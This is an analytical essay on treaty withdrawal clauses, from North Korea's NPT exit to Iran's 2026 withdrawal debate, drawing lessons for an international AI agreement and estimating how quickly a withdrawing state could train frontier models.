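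The three months' notice also came from the test ban, and in 1963 the Americans were thinking about their own withdrawal from it. Bunn and Timerbaev (2005), who had negotiated the NPT for the United States and the Soviet Union, write in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* that some senators might have insisted on a right to resume testing if China began testing. At a meeting of senior officials in Washington, one participant accepted 60 to 90 days' notice but preferred less, according to the State Department's *Memorandum for the Record* (1963). The NPT's drafters kept the same period with hardly any debate, although their treaty had a different purpose. A short notice period suits a government that wants to resume testing quickly, but it is bad for the neighbours of a state that is about to build a bomb.

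The drafters added what the American delegate called a brake on hasty withdrawal. A state had to notify the Security Council as well as the other parties, giving governments a chance to talk it out of leaving. Brazil complained that some Council members would not be parties to the treaty and should not hear a withdrawing state's reasons. The Soviet delegate answered that the Council had the main responsibility for international peace, and the Americans added that its members could discuss any matter affecting peace whether or not they had signed the treaty.

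North Korea was the first government to invoke the treaty's withdrawal clause, which requires a state to give its reasons for leaving. Romania had wanted to drop this requirement, arguing that only the withdrawing government could judge its reasons. The Soviet delegate replied that the other parties should hear the reasons from the state itself, and that a government would think harder about leaving if it had to consider how world opinion would receive its explanation.

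### The notice of March 1993

North Korea joined the NPT in December 1985, reportedly because the Soviet Union required it to do so before supplying power reactors, which never arrived. The treaty requires states without nuclear weapons to bring a safeguards agreement with the IAEA into force within 18 months of joining. North Korea's took effect on 10 April 1992, nearly five years late, as Fischer (1997) notes in *The DPRK's Violation of its NPT Safeguards Agreement with the IAEA*.

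In May 1992 the government declared its nuclear material and showed the agency less than 100 grams of plutonium. It said it had extracted the plutonium from damaged fuel rods in a single operation in 1990. The inspectors sampled the plutonium and the waste from the process, and the two did not match. Their analysis pointed to several operations, which meant that North Korea had undeclared plutonium, though they could not tell whether it was grams or kilograms. The United States then gave the agency satellite images of two undeclared structures, disguised with planted trees, of the kind that usually hold nuclear waste.

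The waste could have shown how much plutonium North Korea had made. In September 1992 the country allowed officials a brief look at one of the sites, where they saw a one-storey building under military control. Later information indicated that the building also had a level below ground. On 9 February 1993 the agency's director general, Hans Blix, formally requested a special inspection, which can cover places and records that inspectors do not routinely see. The IAEA had never used this power at an undeclared site. North Korea refused, arguing that both sites were military and that the agency was relying on information from a third party. On 25 February the board backed Blix and called access essential and urgent.

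On 12 March North Korea announced that it would leave the NPT to defend its supreme interests. It blamed Team Spirit, a joint US-South Korean military exercise, and what it called the partiality of the agency's staff. According to the IAEA's *Report by the Director General of the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1993), the government said it would not change its position until the United States stopped its nuclear threats and the agency became independent and impartial again. Blix replied the same day that the safeguards agreement remained in force until the withdrawal took effect. Four days later North Korea refused to receive the inspectors, accusing some IAEA officials of joining a plot to strangle its socialist system. On 1 April the board found it in breach of the safeguards agreement and reported it to the Security Council.

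The Security Council did not act until 11 May, about two-thirds of the way through the notice period, and then only called on North Korea to comply. Thirteen members voted in favour, and China and Pakistan abstained. According to Bunn and Rhinelander's *NPT Withdrawal*, most members seemed ready to demand that North Korea stay in the treaty and refrain from making nuclear weapons, but China would not agree. North Korea ignored the call. On 11 June, one day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, it agreed in talks with the United States to suspend it.

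### From the suspension to the nuclear test

North Korea had not accepted the special inspection, and for the next year it let the inspectors do little beyond maintaining their surveillance. In December 1993 Blix told the board that this limited access no longer provided any meaningful assurance. In May 1994 North Korea unloaded the fuel from its reactor so hastily that inspectors could not reconstruct the reactor's history, which might have shown how much plutonium the country had made. The IAEA suspended its technical assistance, except for medical projects, and on 13 June North Korea left the agency. In the agency's view, North Korea was still subject to inspection because its safeguards agreement lasted as long as it remained a party to the NPT.

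The United States proposed sanctions, and North Korea repeated a warning that sanctions would mean war. Washington was also preparing for an attack on the reactor and the plutonium plant. Former President Jimmy Carter flew to Pyongyang on 17 June to meet Kim Il Sung, who was willing to negotiate. On 21 October the two governments signed the Agreed Framework. North Korea promised to freeze its nuclear programme, let the IAEA monitor the freeze and remain in the NPT. In return, the United States would arrange for North Korea to receive fuel oil and two modern power reactors worth about $4 billion, and would take steps towards diplomatic relations.

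The IAEA could not inspect the two suspect sites until a significant part of the reactor project was complete, which Fischer estimated would take five to seven years or more. American critics complained that North Korea was being rewarded for stopping something it should never have done, and that other states would copy it. But one of the reactors North Korea had been building could have made enough plutonium for five to ten warheads a year, and nobody offered a credible alternative.

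The arrangement lasted eight years. In October 2002 the United States announced that North Korean officials had admitted to a programme for enriching uranium, the other route to a bomb. North Korea later denied the admission. The consortium supplying the fuel oil stopped deliveries, and on 12 December North Korea said that it would end the freeze. Ten days later it began cutting the agency's seals and disabling its cameras, and on 27 December it ordered the inspectors out. North Korea was still a party to the treaty throughout. The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* gives these dates.

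On 10 January 2003 North Korea declared an "automatic and immediate effectuation" of its withdrawal. It said that 89 days of the notice period had passed in 1993 and only one remained. It also said that it had no intention of producing nuclear weapons, that the safeguards agreement no longer bound it, and that the IAEA had become a tool of American hostility. The Acronym Institute's *North Korea Announces Withdrawal from NPT, January 10* reproduces the statement.

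Mohamed ElBaradei, Blix's successor, answered that withdrawal required three months' notice. The IAEA's board took the same view on 12 February, when it reported North Korea to the Security Council for breaching a safeguards agreement that still applied. *The crisis in North Korea* (Carlson, 2003) calls this a technicality, but it let the board treat the expulsion of the inspectors as a violation.

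The Security Council met on 9 April, one day before the three months ran out. China and Russia had opposed its involvement for weeks, and on 8 April China had held up a statement criticizing North Korea, saying the statement would complicate diplomacy. The members were also divided over the war in Iraq, and North Korea had said it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war. After a closed meeting, the council's president told reporters that the members had "expressed their concern". The United States had helped to put the matter on the agenda but did not press for action, according to *North Korea's Withdrawal From the NPT* (du Preez and Potter, 2003).

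North Korea then entered talks with the United States, China, Japan, Russia and South Korea. In a joint statement in September 2005, it agreed to give up its nuclear programme in exchange for economic aid and security guarantees. On 9 October 2006 it carried out a nuclear test. Five days later the Security Council adopted Resolution 1718, which imposed sanctions and demanded that North Korea return to the NPT and accept safeguards. North Korea let inspectors back in 2007 to confirm that it had shut down its main nuclear complex, but it ended all cooperation with the IAEA in April 2009.

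### The legal dispute

Lawyers disagreed about whether North Korea could revive a notice ten years after suspending it. The Vienna Convention lets a state take back a notice but has no provision for pausing one. If the 1993 suspension counted as taking the notice back, North Korea had to give a new three months' notice. North Korea argued that it had already left and had only postponed the effect in order to talk to the United States. WISE, an anti-nuclear organization, summarized both positions at the time of the suspension.

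If the North Korean argument were accepted, any party could give notice, suspend it after 89 days and keep a right to leave overnight for as long as it liked. The argument also leaves North Korea with outdated reasons, as Bunn and Timerbaev point out. If it was completing its notice of 1993, it had to rely on a military exercise that had ended long ago and on its old quarrel with the inspectors. Its 2003 letter to the other parties complained that President Bush had included it in an "axis of evil" and that the United States might strike it first, but those complaints would need a new notice.

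However, North Korea may have left the treaty even though it gave too little notice. Kirgis (2003), in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty*, reads the three months' notice as a promise, and not clearly as a condition of leaving. On that reading, North Korea could have left at once and owed reparation to any state that could show harm from the short notice. Others expected the withdrawal to take effect on 10 April 2003. Since that date, the length of the notice has mattered little, unless the reasons were also invalid.

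Nobody has clear authority to judge a state's reasons for withdrawing from the treaty. Kirgis argues that Article X leaves the decision to the withdrawing state. International law may require the state to decide in good faith, but the treaty has no procedure for checking whether it did. Bunn and Timerbaev think that the other parties and the Security Council can judge the reasons by the treaty's standard, and that North Korea's fell short. The United States and South Korea had held many joint military exercises before, and the Americans had removed their nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. Bunn and Timerbaev also argue that the inspectors' alleged bias has nothing to do with the treaty's subject matter. This is less convincing, since the NPT requires the inspections. A withdrawal clause should state whether complaints about inspectors are valid grounds for leaving.

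North Korea might have withdrawn even if its reasons had been found inadequate. Nielsen and Simpson conclude that the Security Council may review the grounds for a withdrawal but not block it. Bunn and Rhinelander believe that the Council can forbid a withdrawal or attach conditions. These views differ less than they seem to, because the power to forbid comes from the UN Charter, which lets the Council act against any threat to peace. Such a decision needs nine votes and no veto from a permanent member. The Council would have this power even if the NPT had no withdrawal clause, and Article X only ensures that it learns of a withdrawal in time to use it.

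North Korea was also in breach of its safeguards agreement when it gave notice and when it left. Article X does not prevent a state in breach from withdrawing. Germany proposed in 2004 that the parties agree to rule this out, which suggests that the treaty did not already do so. Ford recounts in the *Fletcher Forum* that even Goldschmidt, who headed the IAEA's safeguards work in 2003, later accepted that nobody could deny parties the right to withdraw. Proposals to reform Article X have mostly focused on what obligations a departing state should have.

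North Korea's status is still unsettled because nobody has ruled on it. The IAEA says it cannot decide who belongs to the NPT because it is not a party itself. Its fact sheet, which covers events up to 2009, records no agreed statement by the parties, by the three governments that act as the treaty's depositaries or by the Security Council. In 2005 the Group of Eight industrial powers urged North Korea to return to full compliance with the NPT, which suggests they still regarded it as bound, but the Security Council's demand in Resolution 1718 that it return to the treaty suggests it had left.

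Governments may find it convenient to leave North Korea's status under the treaty unresolved. If they declared that it had withdrawn, they would be accepting that a state can break the treaty and then withdraw from it. If they declared that it was still a party, they would have to explain why they had let it build nuclear weapons in violation of the treaty. But the safeguards agreement expires if North Korea is no longer a party, so the International Atomic Energy Agency's right to inspect depends on a question that the agency has no power to answer. An earlier agreement, from 1977, covered only two research facilities, not the reactor and the plant that produced the plutonium.

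### A grievance or an escape

North Korea's complaint about the agency had some basis. The IAEA was trying out a power it had never used at an undeclared site, and it was using satellite pictures supplied by the United States. North Korea was still formally at war with the South, and American troops were stationed across the border. A small state could reasonably worry about who would see the findings. It would have more reason to worry under the MIRI draft, because Washington and Beijing would see everything the inspectors learned.

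The agency had used its powers correctly. The safeguards agreement allowed special inspections, and military ownership did not exempt a site. Blix offered to discuss ways of protecting military secrets, as long as inspectors could still take samples. More importantly, the suspicion began with the agency's own analysis of plutonium and waste that North Korea had handed over, before satellite images became an issue. An innocent government could have cleared up the discrepancy by letting inspectors sample the waste. North Korea instead hid the buildings, shut out the inspectors during the notice period and unloaded its reactor in a way that destroyed the evidence. It later made nuclear weapons, despite saying in 2003 that it did not intend to.

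A wish to escape inspection explains North Korea's notice of withdrawal far better than fear of an American attack does, although the government could have had both motives. Bunn and Timerbaev likewise think that North Korea probably gave notice to pursue nuclear weapons without inspection. In 1993 the other parties had strong evidence of this from the inspections. An AI authority would know much less about a state's motives if it had only a withdrawal letter citing supreme interests.

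North Korea's threat to leave the treaty was very effective. It brought the United States into direct talks and led, after another crisis, to the promise of two reactors. It also delayed the IAEA's special inspection for years. In Hirschman's terms, North Korea used the threat of exit to gain voice, then used that voice to keep inspectors from evidence they had a right to see. This is a serious problem for the argument that a right to leave keeps an agency in check, because the threat restrained the IAEA when it was doing its job properly.

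The duty to give reasons did not restrain North Korea. Ahlström finds its justification unpersuasive and sees no sign that having to explain itself moderated its conduct. He adds that it had suffered no negative consequences, which was largely true when he was writing in early 2004. The Soviet delegate had expected a government to hesitate before offering the world a poor excuse, but North Korea offered one in 1993 and relied on it again in 2003.

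### Time to respond

A longer notice period would probably not have changed the outcome. The Security Council had three months in 1993. In 2003 it had three months from the announcement, then another three and a half years before the test. The test is a late marker, because North Korea had been saying since 2003 that it was turning its plutonium into weapons, and it may have had enough for one or two before it left the treaty. But the Council took no decisive action at any point in those years, so it cannot have failed because it lacked a few more weeks.

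The members of the Security Council disagreed about what to do. China preferred negotiation and could veto anything stronger. The United States considered using force in 1994 but decided against it, and in 2003 it did not push the Council to act. North Korea had artillery aimed at Seoul and threatened to respond to sanctions with war. These were reasons for caution, and the talks that governments chose instead froze the plutonium programme for eight years. More time could have helped only if governments had been likely to use it to overcome their differences. North Korea's first nuclear test united them, and they agreed on sanctions within five days, but by then North Korea already had the bomb.

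The notice period's one use was to keep the safeguards agreement in force, which let the IAEA's board find North Korea in breach in April 1993 and again in February 2003 and refer each finding to the Security Council. The board acted within weeks both times, and because it could decide by majority, no single government could stop it. Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China could block the response to a departing state, as China did in 1993 and 2003.

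## Other states that left arms control treaties or threatened to

North Korea is the only state to have announced its withdrawal from the NPT. Governments have left other arms control treaties with much less dispute, usually because they gave full notice and nobody questioned their right to leave. A few have stopped carrying out a treaty without withdrawing from it.

| Treaty and departing state | Notice required | Stated reason | What other parties did | What became of the treaty |
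|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty: Japan, December 1934 | Two years | Japan's lower quota of warships | Britain, France and the United States signed a weaker treaty | Ended for all five parties on 31 December 1936 |
| ABM Treaty: United States, December 2001 | Six months, with reasons | Missile threats from hostile states and terrorists | Russia protested mildly and dropped a separate treaty | Ended in June 2002 |
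| INF Treaty: United States, February 2019 | Six months, with reasons | A Russian missile that broke the limits | Russia suspended the treaty too, and NATO backed Washington | Ended on 2 August 2019 |
| Open Skies: United States, May 2020; Russia, June 2021 | Six months | Russian limits on flights; then the American departure | The rest stayed | Continues among 32 parties |
| New START: Russia, suspension in February 2023 | Three months to withdraw; no rule on suspension | Western support for Ukraine | The United States called the suspension invalid and withheld its own data | Expired on 5 February 2026 |
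| Landmine convention: Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, June to August 2025 | Six months, with reasons; longer for a state at war | The threat from Russia | Some parties expressed regret | Continues among about 160 parties |

### Leaving by the rules

The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, on the theory that neither side would strike first if it could not stop the retaliation. Its supreme-interests clause closely resembled the NPT's but required six months' notice. President George W. Bush gave that notice on 13 December 2001. He cited as extraordinary events the efforts of terrorists and hostile governments to obtain missiles and weapons of mass destruction. Russia had caused none of these events, and nobody had the power to rule on whether they justified withdrawal. Vladimir Putin called the decision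 a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security.

Thirty-two members of the House of Representatives sued, arguing that President George W. Bush needed the consent of Congress to withdraw from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but a federal judge dismissed the case. Two days after the withdrawal took effect in June 2002, the United States began work on an interceptor site in Alaska that the treaty would have forbidden.

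The consequences of the American withdrawal came later and were political. Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 treaty that would have banned multiple warheads on land-based missiles but had never entered into force. In 2018 Putin unveiled nuclear weapons designed to evade missile defences and blamed the American withdrawal for them, though Russia might have built them anyway. Finke assumes that the great powers in an AI agreement would comply mainly because a violation would damage their reputation. A power that withdraws with proper notice doesn't violate the agreement, so it would avoid much of that damage.

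The Open Skies Treaty, which lets its parties fly unarmed observation aircraft over each other's territory, is easier to leave than treaties that require a state to claim that its supreme interests are in danger. A state need only give six months' notice, though the parties must hold a conference within 60 days of it. When the United States gave notice in May 2020, it complained that Russia was restricting flights over Kaliningrad and near the Georgian border. The parties met in July, and the United States left in November as planned. An American law had required the administration to warn Congress 120 days before giving notice. It did not, and the Justice Department later concluded that the requirement was unconstitutional.

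Russia then asked the remaining members to promise not to pass their photographs of Russia to Washington. It did not get the assurances it wanted and left in December 2021. Open Skies still operates, but without the United States and Russia, the two countries that most of the other members had wanted to bring together. An AI monitoring authority could easily face the same demand. If the United States left and Britain stayed, China would want to know whether the inspectors' findings on Chinese data centres were reaching Washington through London.

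### When one notice ends the treaty

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. From 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. President Trump's officials also pointed out that China, which was not a party, had built up a large force of such missiles. The United States gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019 and left six months later. This ended the treaty in practice, because the remaining parties were Russia and several other former Soviet republics, which had all been on the same side.

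The MIRI draft would be in the same position while the United States and China were its main parties. If either withdrew, the loss would be larger than in 2019, because INF had no agency of its own and its inspections had ended in 2001. The draft's technical body would lose half of its governing council and one of its two main sources of money, and could no longer send an inspector from each country to approve a training run. For France and the other members, the treaty would probably have ended in practice, whatever its terms.

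The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 explicitly allowed any party to end it for everyone by giving two years' notice, though not before 31 December 1936. It limited the battleship fleets of the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy, and allowed Japan three tons for every five allowed to the United States and to Britain. At talks in London in 1934, Japan demanded the same limit as those two countries, and they refused. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline for ending the treaty in 1936.

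The two-year notice period gave the other governments plenty of time to respond. They held a conference, which the Japanese delegation left in January 1936, and Britain, France and the United States then signed a new treaty. It limited the size of individual ships but not of whole fleets, and it allowed its parties to exceed the limits if a country outside the treaty did. The parties soon began using this exception.

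The two years' notice also gave the Japanese navy time to prepare. It had begun design studies for a battleship with 18-inch guns in the autumn of 1934, before the notice. The resulting ship, the *Yamato*, was nearly twice the size the treaty allowed. Japan laid the keel in November 1937, ten months after the treaty ended. The treaty did not restrict design work and provided for no inspectors, so Japan could do much of the early work while still complying. Finke identifies the same weakness in an AI agreement with a fixed end date, since developers who expect it to lapse can spend the remaining time preparing. The MIRI draft's restrictions on research would help if inspectors could still enforce them against a government that had announced it was leaving.

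### Suspension

On the day the United States gave notice that it would withdraw from the INF Treaty, it also suspended its obligations, saying that Russia was in material breach. Russia announced that it would suspend its obligations too. In March 2019 the Pentagon said it would start making parts for new ground-launched missiles, and acknowledged that this work would have been inconsistent with the treaty before the suspension. The United States tested a missile on 18 August, 16 days after the treaty ended. The six months' notice therefore delayed the flight test but not the work leading up to it.

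Four years later, Russia suspended New START without giving notice of withdrawal. The treaty, which took effect in 2011, limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 on-site inspections a year. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia refused to let them resume. Russia could have withdrawn on three months' notice by citing its supreme interests, but on 21 February 2023 Putin announced a suspension instead. He blamed Western support for Ukraine, including for Ukrainian attacks on Russian bomber bases, and argued that British and French nuclear weapons should count as well.

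New START had no provision for suspension, and the United States called Russia's suspension of the treaty legally invalid. In response, it also withheld its own data and told Russia that it would no longer accept inspections. Russia promised to respect the treaty's limits. American officials later judged that it might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of 2024, but they could no longer inspect Russian sites to check. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026 with no successor.

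Suspension gave Russia most of what withdrawal would have, without the wait. Russia shut out the inspectors at once, never had to defend a claim that its supreme interests were in jeopardy, and could have resumed compliance by decree. The American limits also stayed formally in place. Russia still promised to restrain only its warhead numbers, which the United States could roughly estimate from satellites and other intelligence. Such intelligence would be a much poorer substitute for inspections in an AI treaty, because a training run inside an ordinary data centre looks much like any other heavy computing job. A state that suspended inspections but promised to keep to the training limits would be asking the others to take its word.

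### The landmine convention's rule for states at war

The 1997 convention banning anti-personnel landmines requires a withdrawing state to explain its reasons and give six months' notice. Unusually, if the state is engaged in an armed conflict when the six months end, its withdrawal does not take effect until the conflict is over. The negotiators evidently wanted to stop governments from giving up the ban when mines looked most useful.

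In June 2025 Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania gave notice that they would withdraw from the Ottawa Convention, which bans anti-personnel mines. Finland followed in July and Poland in August, and all five were out by 20 February 2026. They cited the threat from Russia, which had never joined the convention and was using mines in Ukraine. Other parties regretted the decisions but took no action against them. Under the convention, a state's withdrawal cannot take effect while it is at war. None of the five was at war, so the rule gave them a reason to leave before any Russian attack. It may encourage other states that fear an attack to withdraw early too.

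Ukraine had the strongest reason of any party to want mines, but it could not use the withdrawal clause because it was at war. President Zelensky signed a decree on withdrawal in June 2025. In July, Ukraine instead told the United Nations that it was suspending the convention, which has no provision for suspension. Several parties objected.

The five departures also differ from the American ones because they responded to a state outside the treaty. This could be a common reason for leaving an AI agreement. Finke suggests that a likely basis for claiming changed circumstances would be a non-signatory gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the signatories. If members left one after another for this reason, the agreement would first lose the states closest to the danger.

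### Iran's threats before 2026

Iran has been threatening to leave the NPT for more than twenty years. The British think tank RUSI's *Withdrawing from the Non-Proliferation Treaty Is Iran's Last Option* places a series of threats between 2004 and 2012. In April 2018 the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council called withdrawal one of three options if the United States abandoned the 2015 nuclear deal, in which Iran had accepted limits on uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The United States abandoned the deal two weeks later, but Iran stayed in the NPT.

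On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance with its nuclear obligations, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later joined. In twelve days they destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants that Iran was known to be operating. The IAEA had last estimated Iran's stock of uranium enriched to 60 percent, close to weapons grade, at about 440 kilograms, and has not been able to check it since.

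Iran suspended cooperation with the agency later that month under a law passed by its parliament. It cited safety and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks (Xinhua, *Iran slams IAEA board resolution referring nuclear issue to UN Security Council*, 2026). The safeguards agreement has no provision for such a suspension. Iran remained a party to the NPT and continued to accept some inspections at sites that had not been bombed, such as the Bushehr power reactor.

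In September 2025, European governments forced the return of the UN sanctions that the 2015 deal had lifted. In response, many Iranian members of parliament and the editor of *Kayhan*, a conservative newspaper close to the supreme leader, favoured leaving the NPT. Iran also sought an IAEA resolution against attacks on nuclear facilities, with Russian and Chinese support. It dropped the resolution at the last moment because of American pressure on other members, according to *Is Iran Heading Toward Leaving the NPT?*, from the Israeli research institute INSS. Iran again stayed in the treaty.

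### The withdrawal bill of September 2026

The United States and Israel began a second war against Iran on 28 February 2026 and hit nuclear sites again. In mid-June Washington and Tehran signed a memorandum meant to lead to peace, and Reuters' *UN Watchdog to Resume Iran Nuclear Inspections* (2026) reported on 24 June that inspections would go ahead. The inspectors never reached the bombed sites, and about three weeks after the memorandum the two sides were exchanging strikes again, this time over shipping in the Strait of Hormuz.

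Iranian officials raised the NPT again in August. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said that membership had done nothing to prevent an American attack, and a hard-line member of parliament announced that a withdrawal bill was under consideration. *Is Iran Planning to Withdraw From the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, from the Arab Gulf States Institute in Washington, reports these statements and examines whether they were a negotiating tactic. A new book by the former ambassador Hossein Mousavian gives one reason to think they were more than that. It describes a 2019 proposal that Iran suspend its NPT commitments and open direct talks with Trump at the same time.

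The IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council on 9 September by 23 votes to 3, with 8 abstentions and Russia, China and Niger voting against. Iran's ambassador said the strikes had made safe access to the sites "materially impossible", but the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, said there was no longer any technical obstacle. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) expected no action from the Council, where Russia and China have vetoes. It dates a finding of non-compliance to June 2026, a year later than The Jerusalem Post does, and attributes the finding to Iran's refusal of access after the strikes.

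On 20 September, Iranian lawmakers submitted a bill to withdraw from the NPT to the parliament's Presiding Board (Press TV, *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board*, 2026). Its sponsor, Hossein-Ali Haji Deligani, asked for the most urgent procedure and argued that after two rounds of attacks, membership brought Iran nothing but harm.

Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, a member of the parliament's national security committee, disagreed. He said that Iran would not leave, on guidance from more senior officials, and that it should leave only once it had a nuclear weapon. He argued that even announcing a withdrawal, or debating one in parliament, would hurt Iran and might lead China and Russia to distance themselves. The Egyptian news site Vetogate's *مقترح برلماني إيراني للانسحاب من معاهدة عدم انتشار الأسلحة النووية* (2026) reports both men's arguments.

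### Where matters stood in December 2026

The Security Council discussed the referral on 27 October, and Grossi asked for access without further delay. The referral was Iran's first in twenty years, but Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026) describes it as largely symbolic because of the likely vetoes. Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026), from Russian state media, reported on 1 November that Rezaei had raised the possibility of leaving the NPT if military attacks on Iran began again. On 12 November the Assembly of Experts, the clerics who appoint the supreme leader, called a review of membership an "unavoidable necessity", according to Naharnet's *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty* (2026).

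A week later the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of stonewalling. Inspectors had visited only Bushehr in the previous quarter (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, 2026), and the highly enriched uranium remained unaccounted for. On 23 November the chairman of the parliament's national security committee said that withdrawal bills were ready and lawmakers were willing to pass them urgently, but the leadership had to decide first. The foreign ministry's spokesman said the same day that the treaty applied to Iran as long as Iran belonged to it. *Парламент Ирана готов в экстренном порядке принять закон о выходе из договора* (NEWSru.co.il, 2026) reports both statements.

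On 7 December Iran's nuclear chief, Mohammad Eslami, said that the IAEA had no inspectors in the country, that the leader had not authorized talks, and that Iran had the expertise to rebuild the damaged installations (Press TV, *IAEA has no inspectors in Iran; Leader has not authorized talks*, 2026). Iran had still not announced its withdrawal.

### Did the threat change anything?

It is hard to find a decision that Iran's threat to leave the NPT changed. The IAEA's board voted for the referral less than three weeks after Rezaei and the lawmakers had again raised withdrawal. Grossi did not reduce his demands for access. Iranians had also talked of leaving before the Europeans restored sanctions in 2025 and before the United States and Israel went back to war in 2026. The June memorandum was a real change in American conduct, but Washington's need to end the war was reason enough for it.

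Iran's threat to withdraw may have had some hidden effect, since governments that held back from a harsher measure would not necessarily say why. The September resolution did express support for a diplomatic solution. Analysts quoted in DW's *Will Iran withdraw from nuclear non-proliferation treaty?* (2026) thought the threat might give Iran more leverage than actually leaving. Ardestani's worry about China and Russia supports this view. Both had voted for Iran's side in Vienna, and a notice of withdrawal would have made it much more awkward for them to continue.

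North Korea gained much more from its 1993 withdrawal notice than Iran did from its threats, partly because the notice gave the Americans three months to make an offer. Iran's threats had no date and came mostly from people who could not carry them out. North Korea could also shell Seoul, which made attacking it very dangerous, while Iran's enemies had already shown that they would attack.

I think the larger reason is that Iran had already taken away what the other governments would have lost if it left the treaty. They wanted inspectors at the enrichment plants and an account of the uranium, and they had neither while Iran was still a party. Leaving would have changed little, apart from ending the legal duty that the board kept invoking. Iran could still trade verification, which President Pezeshkian offered in September as part of a wider agreement, but that was an offer to end the suspension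 and did not involve the withdrawal clause.

Iran also had a stronger grievance than North Korea. Two governments, one of them a party to the NPT, had bombed nuclear facilities that were under safeguards. It would be hard to deny that the attacks related to the treaty's subject matter, and a withdrawal notice citing them would probably meet the standard of Article X. But Iran also had uranium close to weapons grade in places it would not disclose, and the attacks strengthened its wish to escape inspection as well as its complaint.

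The MIRI draft allows its parties to sabotage or bomb a facility working towards superintelligence. An attack on a member's data centre might delay a dangerous project, but it would also give that member's government a good reason to exclude inspectors. The four Western powers complained in November that the IAEA had lost track of Iran's enriched uranium for a year and a half. AI chips are easier to move than uranium and much easier to confuse with ordinary goods, so an authority that lost track of several thousand of them would struggle to find them again.

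Ardestani's advice also suggests that a notice of withdrawal may not give the other parties time to respond. On his reasoning, a state should stay in the treaty, keep its friends and say nothing until the weapon exists, so the notice would come too late for them to prevent it.

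## How a state could leave in order to race to superintelligence

Ardestani advised Iran to keep quiet until it had a weapon. A state that wanted a superintelligence might not need as much secrecy, because an AI treaty would let it openly keep most of what it needs.

Suppose the treaty has an ordinary supreme-interests clause with 12 months' notice, and France owns 100,000 advanced AI chips in declared data centres. The chips run existing models for banks, hospitals and schools, which the treaty allows. The engineers who used to train models now maintain them. The French government then gives notice. Nothing visible changes for a year. The inspectors stay, the chips keep serving customers, and France trains nothing above the limit. On the day the withdrawal takes effect, the inspectors go home and France starts the largest training run its chips can support. China starts its own as soon as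 it can, and then the United States does too.

France breaks no rule in this scenario. The MIRI draft would interrupt it by requiring France to give up its large clusters before leaving. Scher and colleagues say this requirement goes beyond what they readily found in past withdrawal clauses. They also concede that their methods for catching secret violations do nothing to prevent open ones. To prevent open violations, they rely on enforcement and export controls, but export controls do not take back chips that a state already has.

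### Notice period and breakout time

Other governments would have more than a year between the letter and the first dangerous model, but they would find it harder to justify a response during the notice period. France is still bound by the treaty then, and inspectors can confirm that it is complying. The only evidence against it is its letter, which does not show why it is leaving. A government that wanted sanctions would have to persuade the rest to punish France for using a right the treaty gives it. Other governments have proof of a race only once France starts a run above the limit. By then the inspectors have left, and they have only the breakout time to respond.

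If a state needed ten years after withdrawing to build superintelligence, other governments could wait for proof that it was racing, and the length of the notice period would hardly matter. If it needed only a month, they would have to act on the withdrawal letter alone. The Security Council's slow response to North Korea's withdrawal notice in 1993 suggests that they might not act.

A long notice period could even shorten the breakout. Japan designed the *Yamato* while the naval treaty still bound it, and France could likewise spend the notice year hiring staff, planning the run and buying chips. Computing capacity grows 2.6-fold in a year, according to *Data Insights*, a series of short findings from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. If France's purchases kept pace, it would leave with the equivalent of 260,000 of its original chips, and inspectors would have counted all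 the chips it had.

### What 100,000 chips could do

A training run takes a certain number of operations, so its length depends on how many chips work on it and how fast they go. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 10^15 operations a second. In practice chips spend much of a run waiting for data or for each other, and 40 percent of peak speed is a reasonable assumption. France's chips would then manage

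100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second.

At that rate France would pass 10^24 operations, where the MIRI draft's ban begins, in about 7 hours. (The earlier figure of under three hours was for chips running at full speed.) It would reach 10^26 in about 29 days. A year of uninterrupted work would give about 1.3 × 10^27 operations.

A state would not have to be a great power to own 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI estimates the world's AI computing power at around 20 million H100s, so that is about half a percent of the total. The best-resourced frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, probably use less than half of the total between them. Much of the rest belongs to owners who have never trained a leading model, but a government could requisition their chips.

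These figures cover only the computation for a single run and leave out most of the work. Before a large run, a developer tests its methods in many smaller ones on the same chips, and some of these fail. If France spent three-quarters of its computing time on such experiments, the 29 days would become nearly four months. France would also need training data and people who know how to keep a run of this size from going wrong. Engineers who had done only maintenance for five years would be out of practice.

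A state that left could use AI models to do some of its research. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that AI systems have begun to automate more of the process of building themselves. Claude leads a quarter of the work on its own successors, according to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. A treaty that lets states keep using existing models would therefore leave them with systems that can do AI research. Epoch AI's figures show the capacity to run AI agents growing 4.6 times in a year, faster than computing power.

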